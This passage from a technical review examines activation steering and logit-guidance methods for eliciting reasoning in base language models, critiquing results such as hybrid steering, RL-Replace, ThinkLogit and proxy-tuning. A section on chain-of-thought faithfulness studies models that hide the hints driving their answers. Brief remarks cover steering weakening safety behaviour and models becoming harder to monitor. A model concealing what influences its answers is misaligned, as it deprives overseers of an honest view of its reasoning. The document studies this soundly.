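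The first version's headline result, 91% for QwQ-32B, fell to roughly 20% when averaged over the ICML version's benchmarks. Changes in method could explain much of the drop, including the removal of a step in which the reasoning model picked the best of several steered tokens. But a measure that can fall this far when the method changes is weak evidence of what training teaches.

Some of the first version's percentages were also uncertain. On GSM8K, the hybrid recovered 82% of a gap of only 2.2 points, which is nine of 11 problems if the test had 500. On MATH-500, the table lists two scores for Qwen2.5-32B without steering, 59.4% and 63.4%, a difference of 20 problems. QwQ-32B's 86.4% is also well below the 93.8% that Azizi and colleagues measured for it on the same benchmark. With their score as the target, the hybrid would have recovered 69% of the gap instead of 91%. When Nasvytis (2025),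 in *Reproducibility Report*, rebuilt the smallest pair, the hybrid scored 15 to 19 points below the base model on GSM8K, depending on how a program extracted the answers. In the original result, it scored only three points below.

The trend with model size also reversed. In the first version, the hybrid did worst on MATH-500 with the two smallest base models, and Venhoff and colleagues suggested that small models might have less clean steering directions. In the ICML version, among the models trained with reinforcement learning, recovery on the two sets of MATH problems falls as model size increases. Less clean directions in small models can't explain this decline. Perhaps more of a small base model's deficit comes from badly organised answers, which are easy to correct, or a handful of vectors covers less of what a large model learns.

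### Other explanations for the contrast

Venhoff and colleagues note that the vectors for the distilled models may be less well optimised. A low recovery shows only that these vectors, with this classifier and these strengths, didn't bring out the skill. Tuning can make a large difference. In the first version, which had fewer strengths to choose from, the hybrid of Qwen2.5-14B and its R1 distillation recovered 39% of the gap on MATH-500 instead of 60%, and none on GSM8K instead of 65%.

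The two kinds of training also change the base model by different amounts. Reinforcement learning changes the preferred next token at only a small share of positions, while distillation teaches a whole style of writing, which may require more corrections of more varied kinds. A few steering vectors could therefore fail to reproduce a distilled model even if the base model were capable of every reasoning step.

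Prompts may have affected the size of the gap. In the first version, the base model and the hybrid both received a prompt asking for step-by-step reasoning. In the ICML version, the reasoning models were told to reason step by step, but the base model received only a bare question-and-answer format. Part of the gap may therefore come from not asking the base model to show its working, and the hybrid can recover that part without reproducing any particular reasoning behaviour. That part could be large, because the opening word "To" alone helped Qwen2.5-Math-7B so much. The 76% recovery would be more informative if it were reported with the base model's score under a good prompt.

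### What the ablations separate

Venhoff and colleagues tested the parts of the first hybrid on MATH-500, using Qwen2.5-32B and QwQ-32B. They kept the general vector active in all three tests. In the first, they used it alone. In the second, they added the trained category vectors but chose among them at random at each token. In the third, they replaced the category vectors with random ones.

| Version | Accuracy | Problems solved | Gap recovered |
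|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 63.4% | 317 | 0% |
| General vector only | 76.8% | 384 | 58% |
| Category chosen at random | 77.8% | 389 | 63% |
| Random category vectors | 77.2% | 386 | 60% |
| Full hybrid | 84.4% | 422 | 91% |
| QwQ-32B | 86.4% | 432 | 100% |

The general vector accounts for almost two thirds of the hybrid's improvement. Venhoff and colleagues had o4-mini compare 500 pairs of answers to find out what the vector does. The base model tended to write short numbered steps and go straight to the formulas. With the general vector, it restated the problem, explained its choices, recalled theorems and checked intermediate results. The researchers interpret this mainly as a change of style. The vector is applied without any information about when a step is due, so most of the gain in this pair of models doesn't depend on timing.

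Applying the trained category vectors when the reasoning model indicates them raises the number of problems solved by another 38. In a test of 500 problems, this is probably more than noise, though the two base scores differ by 20 problems, which is a reason for caution. Choosing categories at random removes most of this gain, which is good evidence that the vectors are not interchangeable.

The comparison with random vectors is less informative. These vectors had length 1, and hidden states are usually much longer, so the vectors may have hardly affected the model unless the researchers rescaled them. This version would then be nearly the same as using the general vector alone, and the scores of the two versions differ by only two problems.

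### Whether a few vectors can carry the answer

Venhoff and colleagues claim that the hybrid's success shows that steering does more than favour certain output tokens. In the first version of the paper, they argue that 15 vectors contain too little information to produce suitable text for hundreds of different problems.

This argument leaves out the reasoning model, which supplies new information throughout the answer. The sequence of steering interventions varies between problems, even though the vectors are the same. In the QwQ-32B pair, the hybrid steered about 98 of the 920 tokens in an average MATH-500 answer. At each of these it used one of 15 vectors at one of six strengths, so each intervention had 90 possibilities and carried up to 6.5 bits of information. This adds up to as much as 640 bits per answer, not counting the choice of which tokens to steer.

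Each intervention can also build on the token probabilities the base model already assigns. Suppose the base model gives "So" a probability of 50% and "But" 30%, while the reasoning model gives "But" the highest probability. To make "But" the most likely token, steering only has to raise its logit relative to that of "So" by slightly more than $\ln(0.5/0.3)$, or about 0.5. A vector that moderately raises the logits of "But", "Wait" and similar words would do this at many points in many problems.

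A fixed bias normally fails because it also acts where it isn't wanted. The hybrid avoids this because the reasoning model turns the steering on only where it would write something different from the base model. Sparse steering therefore makes even a crude token bias more effective, so the sparsity can't be evidence against a token bias.

The training objective in the ICML version also suggests that the vectors may work by promoting particular words, since vectors that only promoted the reasoning model's preferred words at the steered positions would satisfy it. The test with randomly chosen categories doesn't rule this out, since promoting the wrong words should also lower accuracy.

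Some of the steered tokens may contain results that the reasoning model calculated. On GSM8K, 29% of the steered tokens in the QwQ-32B pair were in the category "Numeric computations". If one steering strength led the base model to write "7" and another led it to write "9", the first version of the hybrid kept the digit to which QwQ-32B gave the higher probability. Venhoff and colleagues don't report how often this happened.

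The vectors may still do more than bias the model towards particular tokens. They act well before the output, as does the backtracking vector of Ward and colleagues, which didn't favour "wait". But we can't tell from the hybrid's accuracy whether the vectors are only token biases.

### Inserting the token directly

A simple control would help decide between them. One would insert the reasoning model's preferred token at every position where the hybrid steers, leave the hidden states alone, and let the base model continue. If this recovered as much of the gap as steering does, there would be no reason to think the vectors do more than change the base model's choice of words. If steering did better, the changed hidden states would have to contribute in some other way, probably through the keys and values that later tokens attend to. One could test that route separately by steering at the same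 positions while forcing the base model to write the token it would have written without steering.

In *What RL Brings to Reasoning*, Zhang, Lu and colleagues (2026) ran what amounts to the first of these controls on other models. They trained Qwen3-4B-Base with reinforcement learning, then compared the trained and base models' most likely tokens at every step. Their method, RL-Replace, inserted the trained model's token where the two differed, at about 4% of positions, and sampled from the base model everywhere else. The table shows average accuracy over 16 answers to each of 120 AIME problems.

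| Version | Accuracy | Gap recovered |
|---|---|---|
| Base model | 10.0% | 0% |
| Answer starts with "Alright" | 13.2% | 35% |
| Same start, then the base model's own top token at disagreements | 14.7% | 51% |
| RL-Replace | 18.4% | 90% |
| Model trained with reinforcement learning | 19.3% | 100% |

Inserting tokens recovered nearly the whole gap, with a 95% interval from 77% to 109%. On MATH-500, the method did slightly better than the trained model (85.3% against 84.4%), and it recovered 89% of the gap for Qwen3-8B-Base and 87% for Llama-3.2-3B. These figures are at least as high as the 76% average Venhoff and colleagues obtained by steering base models towards ones trained with reinforcement learning. The models and tests differ, so insertion might not beat steering in the same pair, but the results show that a hybrid can recover this much of the gap without directly changing any hidden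 states.

Sampling sometimes picks an unlikely token by accident, so the comparison with the base model's own top token shows how much of the gain comes from avoiding such accidents. After "Alright", using the base model's top token at the disagreements added 1.5 points, while using the trained model's tokens there added 5.2 points. The particular words therefore matter. Their placement also matters, since the fixed rules that Zhang, Lu and colleagues tried for inserting "Wait" and similar words didn't reproduce the benefit.

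The inserted tokens also changed what the base model wrote afterwards. Its answers grew from an average of 3,248 tokens to 6,217, close to the trained model's 6,504. Changing a few words can therefore lead to long reasoning, with the base model writing the rest of the text itself.

*Sparse but Critical* (2026) reports the same pattern in a larger model, a version of Qwen2.5-32B trained with reinforcement learning. In the paper's reverse experiment, accuracy fell to the base model's level or below when a small share of the trained model's tokens were replaced with tokens from the base model.

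These results support part of what Venhoff and colleagues claim. The base model writes about 96% of the text in RL-Replace, so it seems able to carry out most of the steps once another model has made certain choices. But those choices may be the difficult part of the problem, and the model that makes them can use everything it knows. *Reasoning Can Be Restored by Correcting a Few Decision Tokens* (Shen, Sheng and colleagues, 2026) tests a hybrid in which the reasoning model Qwen3-8B chooses individual tokens in place of Qwen3-0.6B-Base, which has less than a tenth as many parameters. When Qwen3-8B chose about 8% of the tokens, the small model outperformed its own reasoning-trained version. The two models disagreed mostly early in the answer, and planning words were about seven times as common among the largest disagreements as in the text overall. The small model may have been able to follow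 a plan that it couldn't have chosen itself, so a successful hybrid doesn't prove that all the skill was already in the base model.

Token insertion would be especially informative for the distilled pairs, where steering recovered little of the gap. If inserting the distilled model's tokens closed most of it, the base model could carry out the steps, and poor steering vectors would explain the low recovery. If insertion also failed, it would be more plausible that distillation adds new skills.

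None of these hybrids reduces the computing resources needed for reasoning. The reasoning model has to process every token the base model writes, so both models must stay in memory. Anyone who can run the hybrid could therefore use the reasoning model alone. In the first version's ten comparisons, the hybrid never scored higher than the reasoning model that guided it.

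## Replications, transfer tests and side effects

Nearly all of the steering results so far come from the researchers who devised the method. Other studies have tried to reproduce such results or have tested the assumptions behind them, starting with the labels used to compute the steering vectors.

### Whether keywords mark a real behaviour

An easy way to find passages in which a model reconsiders is to search its traces for words such as "wait", "verify" or "alternatively". Zhuang, Yoo and colleagues (2026), in *Reliable Control-Point Selection for Steering Reasoning in Large Language Models*, tested whether the model would reliably reconsider at those points. They collected traces from the 1.5-billion-parameter R1 distillation on 100 problems and found 541 paragraphs by keyword search. For each paragraph, they cut the trace where it began and had the model generate ten continuations.

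For 292 of the paragraphs (54%), none of the ten continuations contained a reconsideration. Only 36 (6.7%) met the researchers' criterion for stability, which was reconsideration in at least eight of the ten. The average rate of reconsideration across all paragraphs was 16.7%.

This doesn't mean that 93.3% of the labels are wrong. A model that reconsiders one time in six may do so sincerely on that occasion, and rerunning it can't show whether the original paragraph contained a real check. What the result does show is that the preceding text rarely settled the matter. Zhuang and colleagues explain why this could spoil a vector by writing the hidden state at a labelled paragraph $b$ as

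$$h_b = z_b\,\delta + \mu_b + \epsilon_b$$

where $\delta$ is the direction for reconsidering, $z_b$ is 1 if the model is committed to it and 0 otherwise, $\mu_b$ depends on the problem and $\epsilon_b$ is noise. If the $\mu_b$ terms cancel when one subtracts the average over ordinary paragraphs, the expected difference is $\bar{p}\,\delta$, where $\bar{p}$ is the average probability of commitment. With $\bar{p} = 0.167$, only a sixth of the possible signal is left to compete with the noise.

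They address this by keeping only the 36 stable paragraphs, which raises $\bar{p}$ to about 0.9 and makes the signal 5.4 times as strong. But if the noise is independent, averaging over 36 paragraphs instead of 541 also makes the random noise about 3.9 times as large, so the net improvement would be closer to 1.4 times. They also remove the four directions along which the hidden states of the questions alone vary most, to keep the subject matter out of the vector.

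The table shows results on MATH-500 with a limit of 4,096 tokens. SEAL is the earlier steering method that uses all the keyword paragraphs. Both methods subtract their vector, which makes the model reflect less.

| Method | Problems solved | Words per answer | Reflection keywords per answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| No steering | 304 | 1,547 | 39.1 |
| Prompt asking for less reflection | 336 | 1,116 | 24.3 |
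| SEAL | 367 | 1,103 | 10.3 |
| Filtered vector | 392 | 1,008 | 10.7 |

The filtered vector reached 78.4%, five points more than SEAL, and the same vector helped two related models. Much of the gain over no steering probably comes from the model finishing within the token limit. Venhoff and colleagues measured 78.6% for this model without steering. When Zhuang and colleagues lowered the limit to 1,024 tokens, the unsteered score fell from 60.8% to 18.2%.

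They ran most of their controls at that lower limit. Filtering alone raised accuracy from SEAL's 42.6% to 49.6%, while five vectors computed from equally small random sets of paragraphs averaged 42.5%. So the choice of paragraphs matters, at least at the strength they used. At half that strength, the filtered vector's accuracy was only 1.6 points higher than SEAL's, and at a fifth it was slightly lower. SEAL's accuracy was still rising at the strongest setting tried, so a stronger SEAL vector might have closed some of the gap. They also chose the stability threshold using MATH-500 itself.

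### What a count of "wait" measures

SEAL and the filtered vector leave almost the same number of reflection keywords in each answer, but the filtered vector solves 25 more problems, so the keyword count doesn't explain the difference.

Counting such words is a weak measure of reasoning. The "wait" that EELo-CoT inserts can appear without a check, and Vitenko's model checked its work without using the word when it switched to Chinese. A higher count could also reflect a bias towards "wait" rather than more reasoning. The stability test has the same weakness because it apparently uses the same keywords to detect reconsideration in the new continuations. It may therefore select places where the word is predictable, whether or not a useful check follows.

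A trace with few such words also does not imply that little reasoning took place. According to the UK AI Security Institute's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026), frontier models increasingly solve hard problems without visible reasoning.

Vitenko's comparison of the model's answers before and after each episode of doubt is more informative, because it shows whether the doubt corrected anything.

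### Whether correctness itself can be steered

Making a model reflect more or less changes its accuracy only indirectly. *On Reasoning Correctness Directions* looks for a direction that represents being on the right track, regardless of the text's style. This is hard to test in ordinary traces, where right and wrong solutions also differ in wording and it is often unclear when a solution went wrong. The researchers therefore trained a model with only 3 million parameters on an arithmetic game in which it combines some of six given numbers to reach a target. The model's traces contain only calculations, the numbers that remain, and a special token for going back to an earlier state.

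In this game, every step can have an exact label for whether the target is still reachable, and every finished trace has a right or wrong final answer. With a target of 425, a state that contains 500 and 75 can still succeed, while one with only 3 and 10 left can't. The paper's example of a dead end, with 3, 10, 10, 50 and 450 left, is solvable, since 50 ÷ 10 × 3 + 10 = 25 and 450 − 25 = 425. This is probably an error in the text, but if the labelling program made the same mistake, some labels are wrong.

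The researchers built directions in three ways:

- They trained a linear classifier to recognise correctness in the hidden states and used its weights as the direction.
- They computed an ordinary contrastive direction from correct and incorrect cases.
- They froze the model and optimised a vector to make a correct final answer more probable, given the steps that the model had already written.

The classifiers predicted the final answer's correctness better than chance early in the trace and reached an AUC of about 0.94 by the end, but steering did not work well. In the main test on attention heads, the best settings corrected 5 of 256 answers, but the contrastive direction made 4 correct answers wrong and the optimised vector made 3 wrong. Adding the classifier's direction at all 22 available heads corrected 3 answers and made 7 wrong.

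The controls make it unlikely that the researchers just picked a bad place to steer. They tried different token positions, strengths and parts of the network. Steering the attention heads that best separated right from wrong had no consistent advantage over steering randomly chosen heads. If the contrastive direction controlled correctness, reversing it should have made the model worse, but neither sign was consistently better. The interventions were strong enough to change how long the traces were and how often the model backtracked. However, the researchers seem to have compared strengths on only 16 problems per setting, so random variation could have affected which strength looked best.

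This result seems to conflict with the large gains that Sinii and colleagues got from vectors trained only on the correctness of answers, perhaps because their base models had simpler faults, such as starting an answer badly, which adding the same vector can correct on almost every problem. The small model already writes a readable final expression 99.3% of the time, but only 71% of its answers are right. Correcting its remaining mistakes requires a different calculation in each state, which a constant vector can't supply.

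The training also differed, because Sinii and colleagues rewarded complete new solutions, while the vector in the arithmetic game was optimised only to make the right answer more likely after steps that might already contain mistakes. A tiny model trained on one game may also lack a general representation of its own progress that a large model has.

### Steering for logical validity

Cho and Kweon (2026), in *Reproducing and Stress-Testing Two Approaches to LLM Reasoning Reliability*, found a similar gap between reading and steering in larger models. They rebuilt LCF, a method published without code. LCF trains small networks to split a hidden state into a "content" part and a "logic" part, then shifts the logic part towards valid arguments.

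Cho and Kweon measured how much more probability a model gave to the valid option on 204 multiple-choice questions about logical fallacies. LCF raised this margin from 6.1 to 7.8 in Qwen3-8B, a difference that could easily be chance (p = 0.56). It lowered the margin from 10.5 to 2.4 in Llama-2-7B and from 14.2 to 3.2 in Mistral-7B, and both drops were statistically significant.

They then tried ordinary contrastive steering, with a gate meant to apply the vector only where needed. At each token, the gate compared the hidden state with stored examples and applied the vector if the nearest ones indicated that steering was needed. This method degraded both models they tested, reducing the margin from 4.0 to 0.7 in Qwen3-8B and from 4.9 to 4.0 in Llama-2-7B.

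The gate turned steering on for 98% of tokens, which is almost the same as steering all the time. Its stored examples were short conclusions, and the task text differed so much from them that the gate classified nearly everything as needing correction. A classifier that works well on its own examples can therefore still be useless for deciding when to steer.

In a separate test, a classifier distinguished valid from invalid conclusions with 82% accuracy at the best point in the network. But adding the corresponding logic direction had about the same effect as adding a random direction of equal length. As the steering strength increased from 0 to 4, Qwen3-8B's margin fell from 4.0 to 2.4 with the logic direction and to 2.1 with the random one.

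These are fair grounds for doubting that the logic direction controls logic, but the test is a poor measure of written reasoning. Without steering, Qwen3-8B picked the right answer from four options only 29.9% of the time, compared with 25% for random guessing. On other questions from the same collection, it scored about 87% when it could write out its reasoning first. The labels are also doubtful, because GPT-4o-mini wrote the conclusions labeled valid, and another model judged only 28% of a sample to be strictly valid.

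The only positive result came from a test on syllogisms. Cho and Kweon wrote valid and invalid arguments with believable or unbelievable conclusions, so that a model couldn't succeed by judging plausibility. When they removed the direction for believability from the hidden states, Qwen3-8B's accuracy on 40 test items rose from 97.5% to 100%, a gain of one correct answer. Llama-2-7B answered "no" every time and stayed at 50%.

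Cho and Kweon also reran RPC, a method that leaves the hidden states unchanged and combines the answers from many sampled solutions, giving more weight to probable ones. Their scores matched the published ones almost exactly, but they reused the solutions that RPC's creators had released, so the match mostly confirms the scoring. On four new kinds of task, RPC's accuracy never differed significantly from that of a majority vote. They consider RPC safer than LCF, mainly because LCF did measurable harm.

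### Steering for faithful traces

Steering can also be used to try to change what a model discloses in its reasoning trace. In *On the Generalization of Steering Vectors for Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness*, Nguyen, Cox and colleagues (2026) gave three models questions with a hint that pointed to a wrong option, such as a remark that a Stanford professor favoured it. They counted a trace as faithful if it mentioned the hint. This is a rough measure, since a model can mention a hint that didn't influence its answer.

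The vectors worked reliably only in the largest model, Gemma-3 12B, where the size of the effect varied by benchmark. The share of traces that mentioned the professor hint rose by 26 percentage points on MMLU (a broad test of knowledge), 10 on BBH (a set of varied reasoning tasks) and 6 on GPQA. Gemma-3 4B hardly changed, and Qwen-3.5 9B showed only small effects that depended on the hint.

On MMLU, the larger model chose the hinted option about as often with steering (35%) as without it (32%), but the share of those answers that didn't mention the hint fell from 31% to 5%. Steering therefore seems to have made the model disclose the hint more often without making it much more likely to follow the hint.

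Nguyen and colleagues built the vector in four ways, and the choice made little difference. They derived one vector from real traces that did or didn't mention the hint and one from artificial examples of both. They optimised the other two, training one of them towards a general sentence about considering any hints. On MMLU, all four raised mentions of the hint by 24 to 28 points. Vectors also transferred well between hints and datasets. The effect of a transferred vector correlated strongly with how well steering worked in the new setting (0.87 across hints and 0.97 across datasets), but hardly at all with how well it had worked in the original setting (0.11 and 0.22). Shared noise inflates the first two correlations, which fell to 0.41 and 0.75 when the researchers measured the two effects on separate halves of the questions.

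It isn't clear from three models in two families that model size explains the results. The researchers chose which layer to steer in each setting with a classifier that fitted its training data perfectly but often did little better than chance on new GPQA questions. Steering might have worked in the smaller models at other layers.

The averages also combine changes in opposite directions. With the professor hint on GPQA, steering made Gemma-3 12B start mentioning the hint in 22% of traces and stop mentioning it in 16%. Accuracy fell by at most 7 points in any setting, and on GPQA the share of incoherent or repetitive traces typically rose by 2 to 3 points.

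### Predicting which vectors will work

A researcher would like to know in advance whether a vector is worth trying. Braun (2025), in *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models*, looked for signs in the hidden states from which one computes the vector, using Llama 2-7B-Chat and 36 datasets about assistant behaviour and personality. If $d_i$ is the difference between the hidden states in pair $i$ and $v$ is the average of these differences, one can measure how well the pairs agree:

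$$\text{agreement} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \cos(d_i, v)$$

Steering was more reliable when the pairs agreed more in direction and when the positive and negative examples overlapped less along $v$. If the pairs point in many directions, their average may describe none of them well. Braun also found that different prompts gave vectors that pointed in different directions but performed similarly, much as Nguyen and colleagues found for their four constructions.

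Bhattarai and Alhanai (2026), in *Signatures of Steerability in Activation Space of Language Models*, extended this to six models and 38 datasets. Their best predictor compares the squared length of the vector with the total variance within the two sets of examples:

$$\text{SNR} = \frac{\lVert v \rVert^2}{\text{Tr}(\Sigma^+) + \text{Tr}(\Sigma^-)}$$

$\Sigma^+$ and $\Sigma^-$ are the covariance matrices of the positive and negative examples, and the trace Tr adds up the variances over all dimensions. Across datasets and layers, this ratio correlated with the effect of steering at 0.69 to 0.82, depending on the model. Agreement correlated almost as strongly, at 0.63 to 0.82. The overall correlation for the ratio was still 0.74 after controlling for either the dataset or the layer.

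Part of this might be due to the length of $v$. If the vectors keep their original length, a longer $v$ raises the ratio and also gives a stronger push for the same multiplier. But agreement doesn't depend on the length of $v$, so length can't be the whole explanation. Bhattarai and Alhanai also made artificial data in which they knew the true direction. In that data, the ratio closely tracked how well the average difference recovered the true direction (rank correlation 0.91).

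High classifier accuracy is a less useful sign that steering will work. A classifier can be accurate by using a small but consistent difference within much larger variation, even when the ratio of that difference to the variation is low. This could be why correctness in the arithmetic game was easy to read but hard to steer. On GPQA, Nguyen and colleagues also found no relationship between how well a classifier could predict mentions of a hint and how well steering worked.

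Bhattarai and Alhanai measured success by the difference between the logits of two answer options, so their predictors show which vectors can favour one answer over another. It remains to be tested whether the predictors also identify vectors that improve a long chain of thought.

### Side effects

Standard benchmarks detect some of the damage that steering does. In *Activation Steering for Aligned Open-ended Generation without Sacrificing Coherence* (2026), one method kept Llama-3.3-70B within about 3 points of its original MMLU score at every steering strength. Another lowered the score by 16 points when steering towards honesty, because it also acted on neutral text that needed no correction. Benchmarks can also miss damage. In *MetaSteer* (2026), steering weakened safety behaviour in some contexts, although scores on MMLU and a truthfulness test changed little.

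Ong, Sim and colleagues (2026), in *Forecasting Side Effects of Activation Steering*, measured side effects more systematically. They computed contrastive directions for 67 behaviours in Gemma-3-4B, Gemma-3-12B and Qwen2.5-7B, and kept the 47 to 52 in each model that reliably changed the behaviour they were meant to change. They then steered with each of these directions at several strengths and used another language model to score every answer for all 67 behaviours.

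Between 33% and 50% of the tested pairs showed a significant side effect, or about 22 to 33 per steered behaviour. The typical size was 0.20 to 0.25 on a four-point scale, compared with about 0.007 for random directions. A single pattern accounted for about 64% of the variation. Many vectors made the model either explain more or become terser, whatever their intended purpose. Differences in answer length explained at most 19% of the side effects.

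This pattern matters for reasoning because a vector meant to encourage checking might also produce more explanation of every kind. Ong and colleagues used everyday requests, such as fixing a short program or booking a flight, so the size of the effect in long mathematical traces is unknown.

The similarity between two steering vectors predicts such side effects poorly. Cosine similarity explained at most 19% of the variation in side effects, and the best measure explained 23%. Any such measure has the same value whichever of the two vectors is used for steering, but the side effects often differ. In Gemma-3-4B, steering towards thoroughness made the model disclose more uncertainty, while steering towards disclosing uncertainty made it less thorough. Among pairs with significant effects in both directions, 18% to 26% had effects with opposite signs.

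Ong and colleagues predicted side effects more accurately. They used unsteered text to estimate how a change at one layer would affect a later layer, then applied a classifier for each behaviour to the estimated effect. For the major side effects they flagged, this method predicted the direction of change correctly in 68% to 78% of cases.

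## Experiments that transfer reasoning through a smaller model's logits

Training a 1.5-billion-parameter model to reason takes far less compute than training a 32-billion-parameter model. If training would change both models' logits in roughly the same way, one can measure the change in the small model and add it to the large model's logits at every decoding step. This requires access only to the large model's logits.

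### From toxic language to word problems

Liu, Sap and colleagues (2021), in *DExperts*, used this idea to make GPT-2 write less toxic text. They fine-tuned one copy of the model on non-toxic comments (the expert) and another on toxic ones (the anti-expert), and added the difference between their logits to those of the original model:

$$z + \alpha\,(z^{+} - z^{-})$$

This multiplies each token's probability by $(p^{+}/p^{-})^{\alpha}$ and rescales the results to sum to 1. The share of prompts for which at least one of 25 continuations was toxic fell from 52.0% to 12.8%, and to 11.8% with experts made from a smaller GPT-2. The method also worked on a GPT-3 model, although OpenAI's interface returned only the 100 most probable tokens.

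DExperts uses its experts to select only among tokens that already had a high probability under the original model, which protects fluency. This restriction could make it harder to elicit reasoning, because a base model may give "Wait" a very low probability.

*An Emulator for Fine-Tuning Large Language Models using Small Language Models* (2023) combined a large base model with a small fine-tuned one in the same way, and gained most of the factual accuracy that fine-tuning the large model adds. In *Tuning Language Models by Proxy* (2024), Liu, Han and colleagues then tested the method, which they call proxy-tuning, on a wider range of tasks. They guided the base version of Llama-2-70B with the difference between the chat and base versions of Llama-2-7B. This closed 88% of the gap to the 70-billion-parameter chat model, averaged over five measures that included toxicity and truthfulness.

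The method worked less well on mathematics. It raised accuracy on GSM8K from 9.6% to 32.0%, closing 53% of the gap to the large chat model's 51.8%. With a small expert fine-tuned on GSM8K itself, it reached 53.9%, compared with 40.6% for the expert alone and 67.9% for a 70-billion-parameter model fine-tuned on the same problems.

Liu and colleagues also measured how proxy-tuning changes token probabilities in equations. It raised the probability of the chosen token by an average of 0.131 to the left of the equals sign, where the model sets up the calculation, and by 0.056 to the right, where it writes the result. They infer that the method helps more with formulating steps than with facts. However, the base model probably already assigns a higher probability to the results, which leaves less room for an increase.

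They also tried GPT-3.5, whose interface returned only the five most probable tokens and could not continue a partly written answer. Proxy-tuning therefore could not guide a long chain of thought. It could only choose one letter in a multiple-choice test about recent news, where it raised accuracy from 54.2% to 56.5%.

### How ThinkLogit works

Zhang and colleagues' ThinkLogit applies the same formula to long reasoning. The main target is Qwen2.5-32B, the guider is the 1.5-billion-parameter distillation of DeepSeek-R1, and the anti-expert is Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B, the base model from which DeepSeek made the guider. At every step, all three models receive the text so far. The method subtracts the anti-expert's logits from the guider's and adds the difference, multiplied by a strength $\alpha$ of 1, to the target's logits.

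Suppose the target has just made a mistake that the guider would reconsider, and the target's logits are 3 for "Now", 2 for "We" and 1 for "Wait". The calculation below uses hypothetical logits for the two small models.

| | "Now" | "We" | "Wait" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Target | 3.0 | 2.0 | 1.0 |
| Guider | 1.0 | 1.5 | 3.0 |
| Guider's base version | 2.0 | 2.0 | 0.0 |
| Guider minus its base version | −1.0 | −0.5 | +3.0 |
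| New logits | 2.0 | 1.5 | 4.0 |
| Probability before | 67% | 24% | 9% |
| Probability after | 11% | 7% | 82% |

Where the two small models assign the same logits, the difference is zero and the target's probabilities don't change. Errors that the small models share also cancel out. If both score the digit 7 above 9 by the same margin, the target can still rank 9 first. An error passes to the target only if reasoning training increased the probability that the small model assigns to it.

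Zhang and colleagues justify the formula with a result about reinforcement learning. If training maximises a reward while penalising distance from the base model, the trained model's log-probability for an answer minus the base model's equals a multiple of the reward plus a constant for each problem. Adding this difference to the target model's log-probability would therefore add the scaled reward.

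The main guider doesn't quite fit this account, because it learned by imitating DeepSeek-R1's text rather than from a reward. Even when a guider is trained by reinforcement learning, the reward is given for a complete answer, while the method chooses one token at a time. In Cohen and colleagues' formula, the ideal boost for "Wait" depends on how often the large model succeeds after writing it. The guider's logits can reflect only how often the small model succeeds, and the large model may be better at finding its mistake after writing "Wait".

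### Results with a small guider

Zhang and colleagues used the hardest problems in MATH-500 (level 5) and 200 programming problems from LiveCodeBench. They sampled eight answers to each problem and averaged their accuracy. The last two columns of the table show results for models of the target's size that other researchers fine-tuned on long reasoning traces.

| Test | Guider alone | Target alone | ThinkLogit | s1.1-32B | R1-Distill-Qwen-32B |
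|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024 | 16.2% | 14.6% | 22.5% | 32.9% | 45.8% |
| AIME 2025 | 18.8% | 8.3% | 19.2% | 25.4% | 35.0% |
| AMC23 | 51.2% | 57.2% | 62.2% | 70.0% | 76.9% |
| MATH-500, level 5 | 47.5% | 44.7% | 55.3% | 72.2% | 72.7% |
| GPQA Diamond | 28.9% | 36.9% | 41.8% | 51.9% | 55.6% |
| LiveCodeBench | 36.2% | 48.3% | 54.1% | 58.0% | 75.4% |
| Average | 33.1% | 35.0% | 42.5% | 51.7% | 60.2% |

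The average gain over the target is 7.5 points (21.5% relative). This closes 45% of the gap to s1.1-32B and 30% of the gap to the large R1 distillation.

Anyone who has the guider could also use it alone, so ThinkLogit should be compared with either the target or the guider, whichever scores higher on each test. Measured this way, the average gain is 5.0 points. On AIME 2025, ThinkLogit gave only one more correct answer out of 240 than the guider alone. The results on GPQA and LiveCodeBench are more convincing, because the target was already well ahead of the guider on both and ThinkLogit still beat the target by 4.9 and 5.8 points.

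The target's answers became much longer. In the first version of the paper, Zhang and colleagues report that the average length on AIME 2025 rose from 1,103 to 5,977 tokens. Words associated with backtracking, checking and changing approach also became far more frequent, as expected when the guider raises their logits directly.

The answers averaged almost 6,000 tokens under a cap of 8,192, so many probably reached the limit. The two fine-tuned models had the same cap, which may have lowered their scores more. For example, if R1-Distill-Qwen-32B could reach 60% on AIME 2024 with a higher cap, the share of the gap that ThinkLogit closes on that test would fall from 25% to 17%. A higher cap might also raise ThinkLogit's score, so the true share it recovers could be higher or lower than measured.

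ThinkLogit did considerably better with a larger guider, the 7-billion-parameter R1 distillation, reaching 35.8% on AIME 2024 and 69.9% on AMC23. Zhang and colleagues take this as evidence that the method transfers reasoning ability and not just a wordy style. However, they don't report how the 7-billion-parameter model scores alone. Azizi and colleagues found that it solved 88.8% of MATH-500, so it may do as well on its own as it does when guiding the target.

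ThinkLogit also worked with guiders trained by reinforcement learning, although the gains were smaller. One guider, trained on a single problem, raised Qwen2.5-32B's score by 2.9 points on both AIME 2024 and AIME 2025. Another, DeepScaleR-1.5B, was trained from the small R1 distillation, so the difference between their logits reflects only the additional reinforcement learning. It raised the large R1 distillation's score from 45.8% to 47.5% on AIME 2024 and from 35.0% to 37.9% on AIME 2025. Each of these four differences could be noise, though all are positive.

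### When and how strongly to guide

In the first version of ThinkLogit, the target model generated the first 100 tokens of each answer without guidance. Zhang and colleagues added this warm-up because guidance from the start could make the text repetitive. Without the warm-up, accuracy on AMC23 fell from 62.2% to 50.9%, below the 57.2% that the target scored with no guidance at all. The later version doesn't mention the warm-up but reports the same scores on AIME and AMC23, so those results presumably still depend on it.

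Starting with "To" was enough to improve Qwen2.5-Math-7B considerably, but ThinkLogit's gain can't come from a better first word if the target writes its own first 100 tokens during the warm-up. The guider could still correct a poor opening later, or help the target finish its solution and state the answer clearly.

The method is also sensitive to the guidance strength $\alpha$. On AMC23, accuracy was 36.6% with $\alpha = 0.5$ and 41.9% with $\alpha = 1.5$, both well below the score without guidance. The drop at $\alpha = 0.5$ is surprising. Perhaps weak guidance makes the target start to recheck its work without helping it enough to complete the check. Zhang and colleagues used $\alpha = 1$ for all their main tests without further tuning, but a new pair of models might need a different value.

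They also tried fine-tuning the target on 10,000 correct solutions written by the guider. The target's accuracy on AIME 2025 stayed at 8.3%, and its answers grew to only 1,535 tokens. This is weak evidence against fine-tuning in general, since s1.1-32B learned to reason at length from a tenth as many traces.

### Training the guider on the target's mistakes

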